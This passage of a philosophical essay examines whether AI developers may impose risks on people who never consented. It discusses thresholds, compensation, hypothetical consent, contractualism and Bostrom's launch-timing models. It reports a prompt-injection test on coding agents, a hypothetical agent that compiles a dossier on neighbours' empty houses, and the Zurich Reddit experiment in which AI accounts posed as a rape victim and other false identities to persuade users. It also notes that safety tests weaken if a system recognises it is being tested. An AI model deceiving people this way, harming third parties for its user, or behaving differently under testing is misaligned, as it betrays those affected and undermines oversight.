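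Ana's decision not to read the terms shows only that she was willing to do without the information in them, not that she was willing to accept whatever the agent might do. Skipping the terms can be sensible, since she can't negotiate them and the law protects her from some of the worst ones. Google acknowledges that customers have rights that no contract can limit. In Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's experiment, people who missed a clause requiring them to hand over a child lost nothing, because no court would have enforced it.

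Competition seems to have done little to improve the contracts, which put most of the risk on the user whichever company she chooses, but it may do more to improve the products. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in material that a coding agent reads could trick it into harmful acts, such as leaking private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models using the automated check, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using a similar feature. Anthropic had an interest in publishing a comparison that favored its own models, but results like these still give OpenAI a reason to improve. They also let Ana compare products on a danger described in the terms she skipped.

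No company can publish a score for a danger that nobody has thought of. Competition also protects customers better than it protects other people. A rival could win Ana's business by keeping her email safer, but it would gain little by protecting Ben, who isn't a customer. Ana might even prefer the agent that compiled the dossier, because it lowered her premium.

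## People who never agreed

Ana can't accept a higher premium on Ben's behalf. If the agent's maker had a duty not to track Ben's absences, it owed that duty to him, so Ana can't waive it. Ben's complaint would be just as strong even if Ana had read every line of the terms and agreed enthusiastically.

Ben has lost some money, but many of the people an AI system endangers will never lose anything. The dossier lists when each house on the street stands empty. If no burglar ever sees it, it is less obvious that the maker has wronged the neighbours merely by exposing them to the risk of burglary.

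### Risks that come to nothing

Philosophers usually approach the question of imposed risk with an example in which someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the man never finds out. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, follows Judith Jarvis Thomson in calling this a "pure" risk imposition. He thinks it violates the sleeper's rights, because no amount of pleasure could justify it, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish it. People therefore seem to have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed.

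It is harder to say what the sleeper has lost. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that the sleeper has lost some autonomy. On his view, a risk is like a trap hidden in a field, because crossing the field is no longer a safe option even if nobody steps on the trap. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, asked in 2013 how the victim can have less autonomy once the gun has failed to fire, since he has all the options he had before. In a later Jotwell review, Kenneth Simons describes a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. Her complaint is simply that she might die, because the sponge could kill her at any time, whatever she does, and so doesn't make any of her choices less safe than the others.

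Oberdiek's idea fits the dossier well, because while the list exists, going on holiday is less safe for Ben than he believes. It fits less well when the danger is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because nothing Ben chose to do would protect him much. He would be more like the patient with the sponge. But even without a single explanation for both cases, it seems clear that exposing him to either danger for no good reason would wrong him.

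### A veto for everyone

If people have a right not to be put at risk, it seems that others should ask them first, but nearly everything puts somebody at risk. Smith points out that a man who makes toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that requiring actual consent would let anyone in a town stop everyone else from driving there or heating their houses with coal. He calls the result "a society of stalemates", while others call it the paralysis problem.

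Even a very agreeable public would block almost everything. Suppose a developer asks 10,000 people for permission, and each has a 0.1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The probability that they all agree is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or 0.0045%.

If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that 10,000 people all agree is about 1 in 22,000. With only 693 people, it is below half. Real refusals aren't independent, because people talk to each other and read the same news, which makes unanimity somewhat more likely. But a veto also gives people a new reason to refuse, since the last person to agree can demand a large payment. A developer that releases a model worldwide couldn't list everyone it needed to ask. Green considers it "incredibly impractical" to give a detailed consent form to everyone in just the United States.

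A veto also favors the people who don't want a technology over the people who do. One refusal could keep an AI system that discovers drugs from every patient who might benefit, and those patients never agreed to go without it.

So a lack of consent alone can't make a release wrong. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Drivers don't have the people's consent either, so the objection succeeds only if whatever excuses the drivers doesn't also excuse the companies.

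### Risks too small to ask about

One possible excuse is that the risk from each driver is tiny. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed thresholds for concern about a risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and few are above 1 in 10,000. He adds that these figures reflect what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable.

Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could justify any such threshold. If stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, no harm is too small to count, and it is hard to see what would set a minimum probability. Smith gives an example in which a threshold clearly permits too much. Suppose the limit is 1 in 500,000, and the gunman picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded. If each has six chambers, the sleeper's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, which is below the limit, but shooting at him is still outrageous.

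The gunman's intentions don't explain why his act is wrong. Smith imagines that the gunman's toaster is broken and somebody has promised him a slice of toast if he plays the game. He only wants toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but this hardly makes what he does any better. AI companies don't want to hurt anyone either, but their good intentions are not much of a defence if the risk is otherwise unjustified.

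A threshold on each person's risk also takes no account of how many people are exposed. In a case Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river, where a million people would each have a 1 in a million chance. A threshold between those two figures would protect the neighbour but nobody on the river. But if the risks to the people on the river are independent, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

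Suppose 8 billion people each face a 1 in a million chance of death. If the risks are independent, about 8,000 people will die. If the danger is a single catastrophe that kills either everyone or no one, probably no one will die, but there is a 1 in a million chance of human extinction. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both. A threshold for individual risk would therefore permit both or neither, though most people would probably want to distinguish between them.

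The most advanced AI may not fall below the threshold anyway. According to Yampolskiy, engineers at leading companies estimate a 1–20% chance that AI will kill everyone, which is 10,000 to 200,000 times higher than 1 in a million. These estimates are guesses, but the threshold excuses a company only if it has good reason to think its risk is lower, and a guess isn't a good reason.

Studies can also miss harms that are large enough to matter. Hansson explains that studies of disease can reliably detect an increase only if it is about 10% or more. If a disease already kills one person in ten, a product could kill another one in a hundred without researchers detecting it. A chatbot that made depression slightly more common could likewise harm many people without anyone noticing a change in the figures.

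Smith proposes measuring some risks by how much explanation the harm would need. If making toast led to a neighbour's death, people would look for a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. They wouldn't need one if the gunman killed the sleeper, however many revolvers he had to choose from. Smith suggests that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of an action, meaning a result that needs no special explanation.

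This works well for Ben but is less helpful with a worldwide catastrophe. In Ben's case, the agent didn't have to malfunction to compile the dossier, because Ana had asked for cheaper insurance and it found a way to get some. Yampolskiy thinks disaster is the normal result of building superintelligence, while a developer might answer that several safeguards would have to fail at once. Nobody understands these systems well enough to say which failures would need a special explanation.

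### Paying for the harm

Perhaps drivers don't need everyone's permission because they, or their insurers, pay the people they injure. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that only some risks require the consent of the people exposed to them, but that someone who imposes a risk may have to compensate a person it harms. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks when that payment should come.

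His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and gets no benefit from air travel. Ten million people in Jeb's position each have a 1 in a million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from a plane, so about ten will be hit. Jeb is hit and loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would compensate him fully, which on Nozick's definition means leaving him no worse off than if the accident had never happened. The payers could give $500,000 to each victim, or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. Both schemes have the same expected value for each person, but it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that the 50 cents was his compensation.

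An AI company that gave everyone a free chatbot and paid nothing to the people it harmed would be offering something like the 50 cents. On the approach Endörfer prefers, people who foreseeably suffer severe harm are owed payment afterwards, and if they aren't paid enough, they may be able to object to the whole practice. Since no payment is enough for harms that money can't repair, people who suffer those harms would regain the veto.

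Compensation could work fairly well for Ben. Somebody could refund the extra premium and delete the dossier, and the $100 liability caps in the companies' contracts shouldn't limit his claim, since he never agreed to them. But he would first have to find out why his premium rose, and even the insurer may not know how Ana's agent produced its comparison.

Nobody can compensate the dead, however, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Even a disaster with survivors could cost far more than the company responsible is worth. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (Hayenhjelm, 2018) explores two versions of a principle that applies to such cases. Under the first, it is wrong to risk harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. Under the second, it is wrong to risk harm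 that is reparable in principle but too large for anyone to realistically repair.

This principle would presumably allow driving, because a road death is irreversible for the victim but, unlike human extinction, doesn't destroy a whole kind of thing. But if the principle forbids even the faintest chance of an irreparable loss, it leads to paralysis again, because nobody can prove that an ordinary laboratory experiment won't end in disaster. So it also needs a probability threshold, though a far lower one than for ordinary deaths. I find the principle persuasive for dangers that developers themselves take seriously, and much less so for dangers that are merely conceivable.

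*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious problems with using either thresholds or compensation to rescue a right against risk. Hansson therefore tries a different approach.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and asks what could override it. He considers five rules, each meant to fix a fault in the one before. A person may be exposed to a risk only if:

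1. Somebody gets a benefit that outweighs it. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours' health as long as the rest of the country gained enough.
2. She herself gets a benefit that outweighs it. This would stop nearly all traffic, because most strangers' car journeys do nothing for her.
3. She gets such a benefit, or everyone shares the same risk and she gains from the arrangement. Now people can drive, because each gives the others the same permission, but they can only exchange like for like.
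4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. She might live near a factory whose products she never uses, while its customers live near one that makes things she needs.
5. That system is also equitable. This rules out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work for only a slightly better life than it would have had outside society.

Hansson provisionally adopts the fifth rule. It seems to me the best account of why drivers don't need everyone's consent. Under this rule, whoever imposes a risk must be able to explain why each person exposed to it should bear it, and showing that the risk is worth taking overall isn't enough.

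Ana's agent does badly by this standard. Ben may benefit from AI in other ways, such as better medical care, but here the agent saved Ana money while Ben paid more. Giving Ben his own agent wouldn't make the exchange fair. His agent would compile a similar dossier to make his house look safest, and soon everyone's absences would be on file, but hardly anyone would pay a lower premium.

A worldwide catastrophe is even harder to fit into a fair exchange. A farmer who never uses AI would die along with the company's shareholders, but she would have received much less of the benefit, and she can't impose a similar risk on them in return. Governments could spread the benefits more widely, but that would solve only part of the problem. Accepting many small risks tends to work to people's advantage because gains and losses even out over many decisions. Hansson notes that no gains elsewhere could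 offset a nuclear war.

People could also reasonably disagree about whether the gamble is to their advantage. A patient with a fatal disease might accept a 1% risk of death for an AI that could find a cure. A healthy parent of small children might refuse the same odds. Each can decide for herself whether to have an operation, but when an AI endangers everyone, the patient can't take the risk without exposing the parent to it too.

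### The Reddit experiment

These excuses are meant for risks spread across large numbers of people whom nobody could realistically ask. They are much weaker for someone who singles out particular people and does something to them.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, describes three kinds of AI reply, randomly assigned to posts. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their last 100 posts and comments. The third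 kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and chose one by knockout tournament. The researchers say they reviewed every comment for harmful content.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers excluded those later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. No forum member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

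The human figure includes careless replies, so it makes the AI look better than a comparison with skilled debaters would. But the personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. A delta shows that someone found an argument convincing that day, but doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted. Profiling the users brought almost no measurable benefit, since the difference between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error.

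The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. In 43%, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, and in 67% it either did this or referred to the identity of the person it was addressing.

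The forum banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The university initially defended the project's insights and called the risks minimal. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the researchers did not follow recommendations from the university's ethics committee, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Research Live reported that the researchers later apologised more fully to the users and permanently stopped using the data.

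The users had asked strangers to argue with them, but they had not agreed to hear from a machine that pretended to have been raped. Even if the risks were minimal, as the university claimed, that would not make up for the lack of consent.

The veto problem doesn't excuse the researchers either. They knew whom they were replying to, and they could have asked the moderators without alerting every user. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers, especially those who approached them first. With their help, the team could perhaps have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to unspecified experiments, much as biobank donors agree to unspecified studies.

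Individual volunteers still couldn't have consented for the whole forum. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that research ethics emphasises individual consent, but AI experiments in online communities may also harm the communities themselves. If members stop believing they are talking to people, the forum loses much of its purpose, even for those who never met a bot.

Ben's complaint about the dossier is more like the Reddit users' complaint than a pedestrian's objection to traffic. The agent used information about him specifically, and it could have left him out, though Ana would have received a smaller discount. So the maker can't answer him by pointing out that society would stop functioning if everyone had a veto.

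### Children and people not yet born

A young child can't give valid consent even if somebody asks her. Her parents can authorise surgery for her, but only because their job is to look after her interests. A mother may agree to an operation her son needs, but not to a dangerous operation on him that would benefit only her.

Ana could therefore let the agent manage her daughter's school calendar, but she couldn't expose the girl to a serious danger to get cheaper insurance. She has no authority over Ben's children. If a release endangered every child in the world, some parents would refuse, so asking parents would bring back the veto problem. If we waited until the children were old enough to judge for themselves, an AI companion they grew up with may already have shaped their tastes.

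People who don't exist yet can't agree or refuse, so if developers needed their consent, every action with lasting effects would be forbidden. *The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) shows that a similar problem arises without any consent requirement. Everyday actions have large long-term effects that nobody can foresee. A trip to the shops might delay a stranger, change whom he meets and so alter who is born, and some of those people or their descendants will kill others. The trip may prevent as many deaths as it causes, but many moral theories treat doing harm as worse than failing to do good, so the deaths prevented don't make up for the deaths caused. Such theories seem to imply, absurdly, that people should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill suggest accepting, in practice, a demanding duty to benefit others over the long term.

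A developer shouldn't take much comfort from the absurdity. The shopper has no more reason to expect harm from going out than from staying at home, but someone who buries nuclear waste in thin barrels does, even if she can't say who will be harmed or when. A company whose own staff warn that a model could do lasting damage is more like her than like the shopper.

Extinction is different because the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist, and so could not complain. Everyone alive could object that nobody had asked them, but that objection doesn't cover later generations. Anyone who thinks the absence of those generations would be the worst part of the catastrophe needs a reason other than lack of consent to prevent extinction.

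## What informed people would agree to

The maker of Ana's agent never asked Ben for his consent, and nobody can ask people who don't exist yet. The maker might still argue that Ben would have agreed to the release if someone had explained it to him properly. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning agreement that people have not given but would give under specified conditions. The claim changes with the conditions. Saying that a patient who refuses an operation might have accepted it if he had known more about it is different from saying that he might have accepted it if he had been less afraid.

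### Three uses of an imagined "yes"

Hypothetical consent is sometimes only evidence of what a person wants. Someone asleep on a train at the last stop would presumably like a stranger to tap her on the shoulder. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, credits Dougherty with this example and suggests that, when so little is at stake, her hypothetical consent may matter only as a sign of her wishes. Software may eventually supply better evidence of people's wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that highly reliable algorithms or language models will predict that patients who refuse a treatment would be glad to have had it.

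Hypothetical consent can also substitute for actual consent when a person can't be asked. A doctor may give an unconscious patient a life-saving blood transfusion because the patient would have agreed to it if awake. For similar reasons, hospitals turn to a relative or to written instructions when a patient can no longer decide.

The third use is as a test of fairness. Immanuel Kant thought that respecting people requires treating them only in ways they could rationally consent to, whether or not they actually had. Many later philosophers count a society's rules as justified if idealised people would choose them. This kind of argument doesn't depend on whether Ben in particular would have said yes.

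### "No contract at all"

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection in an essay on John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by asking what people would choose. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a pale form of a real one. Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, illustrates this with a man who weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because, he says, she would have agreed to pay it. Even if she would have agreed, he has no right to the money.

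Dworkin added that the imagined agreement is not itself a reason for Stark to pay the man. If she would have agreed, she would have had reasons, such as wanting a tidy garden at a low price. Those reasons may count in favour of paying him, but they would count just as much if nobody mentioned a contract.

Stark accepts that hypothetical consent can't justify forcing anyone to do anything. But she thinks critics have confused whether a political principle is justified with whether people must obey it. An American can regard the Canadian government as legitimate without having to obey Canadian law at home. In her view, the choices of idealised people can show that a principle is justified, but the duty to obey it needs another basis. Rawls, for example, relied on a natural duty to support just institutions.

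She also denies that the agreement adds nothing to the justification. Some rules may be fair because people in a fair position would choose them, much as a properly run lottery entitles the winner to the prize. If the choosers have no independent standard to match, their choice is part of what justifies the rules.

Enoch's defence starts with a hypothetical case of two unconscious patients who need transfusions. One would have been happy to have it, while the other is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious objection. Neither has said anything, and survival would be equally good for both, but the doctor has an extra reason to hesitate before treating the second.

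A third patient would also have refused, but only because he is terrified of needles, and Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him anyway. He probably sees his fear as an affliction, whereas the Christian Scientist sees her refusal as part of who she is. Consent partly protects people from treatment that goes against their deepest commitments, a concern Enoch calls nonalienation, and a doctor can respect those commitments without hearing from the patient. Nonalienation also gives Enoch an answer to Dworkin's second point. A patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, so the fact that she would have agreed explains the permission better than any one of her reasons.

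Consent also settles who gets to decide, which Enoch calls sovereignty. His daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health. This doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, but once he insists, she can't refuse on the grounds that a more reflective version of him would go without it, because the decision is his. Enoch thinks politics is largely about sovereignty too, since a dictatorship that happened to suit everyone's deepest values would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

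The first use is therefore still acceptable, as long as nobody treats the evidence as a substitute for asking. Enoch mentions a colleague who would lend a book to anyone who asked but would resent anyone who took it without asking. The moderators of the Reddit forum seem to have felt much the same about researchers.

The second use is justified only for people like the unconscious patient, who can't answer and can't wait. Ben is awake and lives next door to Ana, so she can ask him. A developer can't ask everyone in the world, but its position still differs from the doctor's. The doctor is guessing one person's answer and may well be right, while a developer that guesses "yes" for billions of people is certainly wrong about some of them.

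The remaining question is fairness. The maker can ask whether Ben would have reason to accept a general rule that allows agents like Ana's to be sold. If he would, that would support the rule, though by Stark's reasoning it still wouldn't amount to his permission.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Most people would choose rules that suited themselves. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls therefore imagined people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Since each of them could turn out to be anyone, they have to take everyone's interests into account.

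Suppose ten households on a street are deciding whether to adopt a rule that lets insurance agents use doorbell footage. The rule would raise the wellbeing of nine households by 10 points each and lower that of the tenth, whose house is often empty, by 30. Without the rule, nothing changes.

The economist John Harsanyi had published a similar idea in the 1950s. He gave the chooser an equal chance of being each person, so here she would expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6 points, and she would vote for the rule. In general, such a chooser wants the highest average wellbeing. Rawls thought she should compare the worst positions instead. The worst position is −30 with the rule and 0 without it, so she would vote against it. This way of choosing is called "maximin" because it maximises the minimum.

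Maximin is an absurd guide to everyday life. Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that a New Yorker who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a bad one at home, because the plane might crash. Rawls agreed that it was not a general rule for decisions under uncertainty, but thought it made sense under three conditions: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, she cares little about gains above what she can be sure of, and some of the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. The flight to Chicago fails the first condition, because airline records provide a sound basis for estimating the risk of a crash. The release of a powerful new AI system meets the first and third fairly well. The second is doubtful, because a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what such a system could discover.

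Behind the veil, Rawls's choosers don't know who they are, but they do know the general facts about how societies work. AI is hard to consent to for a different reason, which is that people can't foresee what it will be able to do. Harsanyi can give a chooser a one-in-ten chance of being in each household because there are ten households. Nobody can use a similar count to work out how likely an agent was to compile a dossier on Ben's street.

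### Judging a risk before or after

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon drops the veil in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). People know who they are and look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare objections one person at a time, so many small benefits can't simply add up to outweigh one person's terrible loss. This version of social contract thinking, called contractualism, seems well suited to protecting Ben. But contractualists have to settle whether his objection to a risk depends on his prospects beforehand or on what he ends up losing.

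In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that is about to kill a million children, with time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first will certainly save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of no protection. The second plausibly offers every child better prospects, so nobody has grounds to object to it beforehand. But about 1,000 children will then die, and their parents could say that they died to spare other children a limp.

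Frick thinks we should judge a principle by each person's prospects beforehand. Sophia Reibetanz had argued in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) that if we know a principle will seriously harm somebody, that person's objection should have its full weight even though we don't yet know who it will be. Her view gives full weight to the objections of the children who die, but it might also rule out all air travel, because we know that falling debris will eventually hit somebody like Jeb, the Amish farmer.

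Judging a plan only by people's prospects can also justify terrible acts. Suppose a government held a lottery to choose a few citizens for deadly medical experiments, and the results saved many more people than the experiments killed. The lottery would raise everyone's chance of survival, but experimenting on the people chosen would still be monstrous. Frick argues that a risky plan must be justifiable to each person at every stage. The lottery fails this test because, once the government has drawn the names, it cannot justify the plan to the people it is about to kill.

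This test is useful for AI developers. In January, the maker of Ana's agent might have been able to justify exposing everybody on her street to a small risk. If the maker learned in June that the agent was harming Ben, it would have to give him a justification for keeping the agent running, and his good prospects in January would no longer be enough.

### The missing number

A simple example shows how much information these theories require. Suppose releasing an AI system will make everyone worse off by 100 points with probability *p*, and better off by 2 points otherwise. If the developer doesn't release it, everyone stays at 0.

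Behind Harsanyi's veil, a chooser would want the release if its expected value was positive:

2(1 − *p*) − 100*p* > 0, or equivalently *p* < 2/102 ≈ 1.96%.

At a 1% risk, the release is worth 0.98 points to each person on average, and at 3% it is worth −1.06. Maximin doesn't use *p*; it compares only the worst outcomes, −100 and 0, and so forbids the release at any probability above zero.

The veil makes no difference here because everybody shares the same fate, so learning that she is Ben, Ana or the head of the company wouldn't help a chooser decide. She needs to know *p*, but she can't know it for a system whose abilities nobody can foresee. The engineers' estimates of 1–20% for human-level AI lie on both sides of the 1.96% line. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier calculation of this kind, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity,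 but called any such figure "necessarily very speculative".

A cautious chooser could decide without an exact figure for *p* if someone could show that it was below a certain ceiling. If the range were 0.1–1%, she could assume 1% and still accept. If it were 1–20%, assuming 20% would give an expected value of −18.4, and she would refuse. Testing might establish a ceiling for familiar dangers, but it is hard to see what evidence could establish one for outcomes that nobody has thought of.

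Reducing the possible loss works better than guessing its probability. If firm limits on what the system could do cut the loss from 100 points to 4, the release would be worth it at any *p* below one in three, so a chooser could accept it while still very unsure of the odds. This is another reason to want limits such as spending caps, at least while they hold.

Maximin doesn't require probabilities, but it does require a complete list of outcomes, because nobody can compare the worst outcomes if the worst one isn't on the list. It also requires a safe alternative. If a patient will die without a drug that the AI might discover, her worst outcome is death whether or not she consents, so maximin can't help her choose.

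Suppose that 1,000 people each run a separate 1% risk instead of sharing one. Each person's prospects are the same as before, so the release is still allowed under a theory based only on prospects before the outcome is known. But about ten people will lose 100 points so that the others can gain 2, and under Reibetanz's principle an objection from any one of them would probably be enough to rule out the release. Her principle doesn't apply in the same way to the shared gamble, because nobody knows that anyone will lose. A rule designed to protect victims would therefore be stricter about ten separate accidents than about a small chance of disaster for everyone, though most people consider the second worse.

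### What AI researchers assume people would accept

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies hypothetical agreement to all of humanity. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. If someone picks box A because she believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, she really wants box B. The AI would make the same kind of correction for everyone and act where the corrected wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to need stronger evidence to conclude that humanity would say yes than to conclude that humanity would say no.

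His proposal assumes that wiser versions of people would agree about a good deal, and that actual people would accept being governed by them. The diamond example makes the second assumption look safer than it is, because anyone who opened box A would immediately admit the mistake. On larger questions, a person may not recognise her supposedly wiser self's opinion as her own, and Enoch's point about the salt applies fully. The proposal also can't justify releasing such a system, because only an extremely capable AI could work out what humanity would want, and somebody would have to build that AI before anyone could learn whether humanity would have agreed to its being built.

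In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested Rawls's veil experimentally in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group, for instance with gathering wood in fields of unequal quality. The assistant could either increase the group's total or give priority to whoever was worst off. People who didn't know their position chose to help the worst off more often than people who knew it, and attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the difference. Those who didn't know also mentioned fairness more often when giving their reasons, and were more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position.

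The experiment is based on the assumption that people would accept a principle they had chosen without knowing whether it would benefit them, and the last result gives that assumption some support. But the participants knew what the assistant could do, so the studies provide some evidence about how to share the benefits of a predictable machine and very little about whether to release an unpredictable one.

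Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind has looked for principles that people with different values could all accept. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers three ways of identifying them: looking for values that different moral traditions already share, asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and combining people's actual views by voting or similar methods. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that standards such as following the user's intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless" are incomplete and neglect the need to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects. They think the right principles are the ones that fair processes produce.

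This identifies what went wrong on Ben's street better than most accounts do. Ana's agent helped her as she intended, by getting her cheaper insurance, but nothing in its instructions represented Ben, who also had a claim to consideration. Gabriel and Keeling have to assume that people who disagree about what is good would still accept the results of a process they considered fair. That is a more modest assumption than Yudkowsky's, though people also disagree about which processes are fair.

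An AI might even apply the test of hypothetical consent itself. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss a proposal for AI systems to use quick approximations of what people would agree to, because working it out in full each time would take too long. They suggest a version based on impartial deliberation. An agent built this way would have to check whether Ben could reasonably accept the dossier before sending it to an insurer. Even a crude approximation would show that he couldn't. Hypothetical consent is most reliable when used like this, as evidence in a particular case. But the check would also have to work in situations nobody had tested, and a developer can't fully foresee at release whether it will.

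### Bostrom's operation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now want a global ban on developing advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies that risky surgery for severe heart disease is a better analogy for superintelligence than the Russian roulette comparison some people make. The patient might die on the table, but without surgery the disease will kill her. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

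His simplest model counts only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently *x* < 97%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. In the earlier example, where the possible loss was 50 times the gain, the limit was below 2%. The method can therefore support almost any recommendation, depending on what people stand to gain and lose.

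Bostrom doesn't treat 97% as an acceptable risk, and most of the paper makes the model more realistic. If safety research steadily reduces the danger, waiting can be worthwhile. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for some months or a few years before launching it, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the actual system to study. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work underground or into the military, and says that his models don't by themselves support particular policies.

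These models assume a good deal about the gambles people would take. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, and he adjusts for this with a standard formula for risk aversion. In the formula's simplest form, with the value he takes from health economics, a life *n* times as long is worth *n*^0.74 times as much. A person with that attitude would refuse the coin toss for double her remaining years but accept it for anything over about 2.55 times as many, because 2.55^0.74 is roughly 2. Someone with 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of immediate death for a 50% chance of living another 103 years. Plenty of informed people would surely refuse that gamble. Even with the adjustment, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%.

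In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the first AI system is, so he treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. This is a reasonable way to explore how a decision-maker should respond to evidence, but the average starting risk of 50% comes from the choice of levels rather than from anything known about AI. The decision-maker then learns from safety tests, which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Those tests would be less informative if the system recognised that it was being tested.

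Unlike the operation, which has one patient, a launch would affect everyone, and Bostrom points out that people's interests in its timing differ. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so other things equal they should prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy and comfortable people. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to favour an earlier launch. Maximin, which Rawls also defended out of concern for the worst off, ruled out the release in the earlier example, but everyone in that example was safe until the release, whereas Bostrom's worst-off people are already dying.

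Averaging over everyone alive is close to Harsanyi's method, but it leaves out future generations. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he regards this standpoint as a possible part of a more plausible view, not as the correct one all things considered. Giving weight to future generations would lower the limit considerably.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and he objects partly because the race to superintelligence might kill him before he turns 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, a man his age should be more willing to hurry than his younger colleagues. But Bostrom also notes that people may reject the timing that looks best for them because they judge the risk differently, or because they care about a grandchild who has more time to wait.

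## Whether a political procedure can stand in for consent

People who disagree about when to launch a superintelligence can't each have their way, because a launch affects everyone at once. Countries usually settle such questions by voting, or by electing people to decide. If voters had approved agents like Ana's, the maker could tell Ben that he had his say and lost, which is a different defence from claiming that he agreed.

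### The outvoted have not agreed

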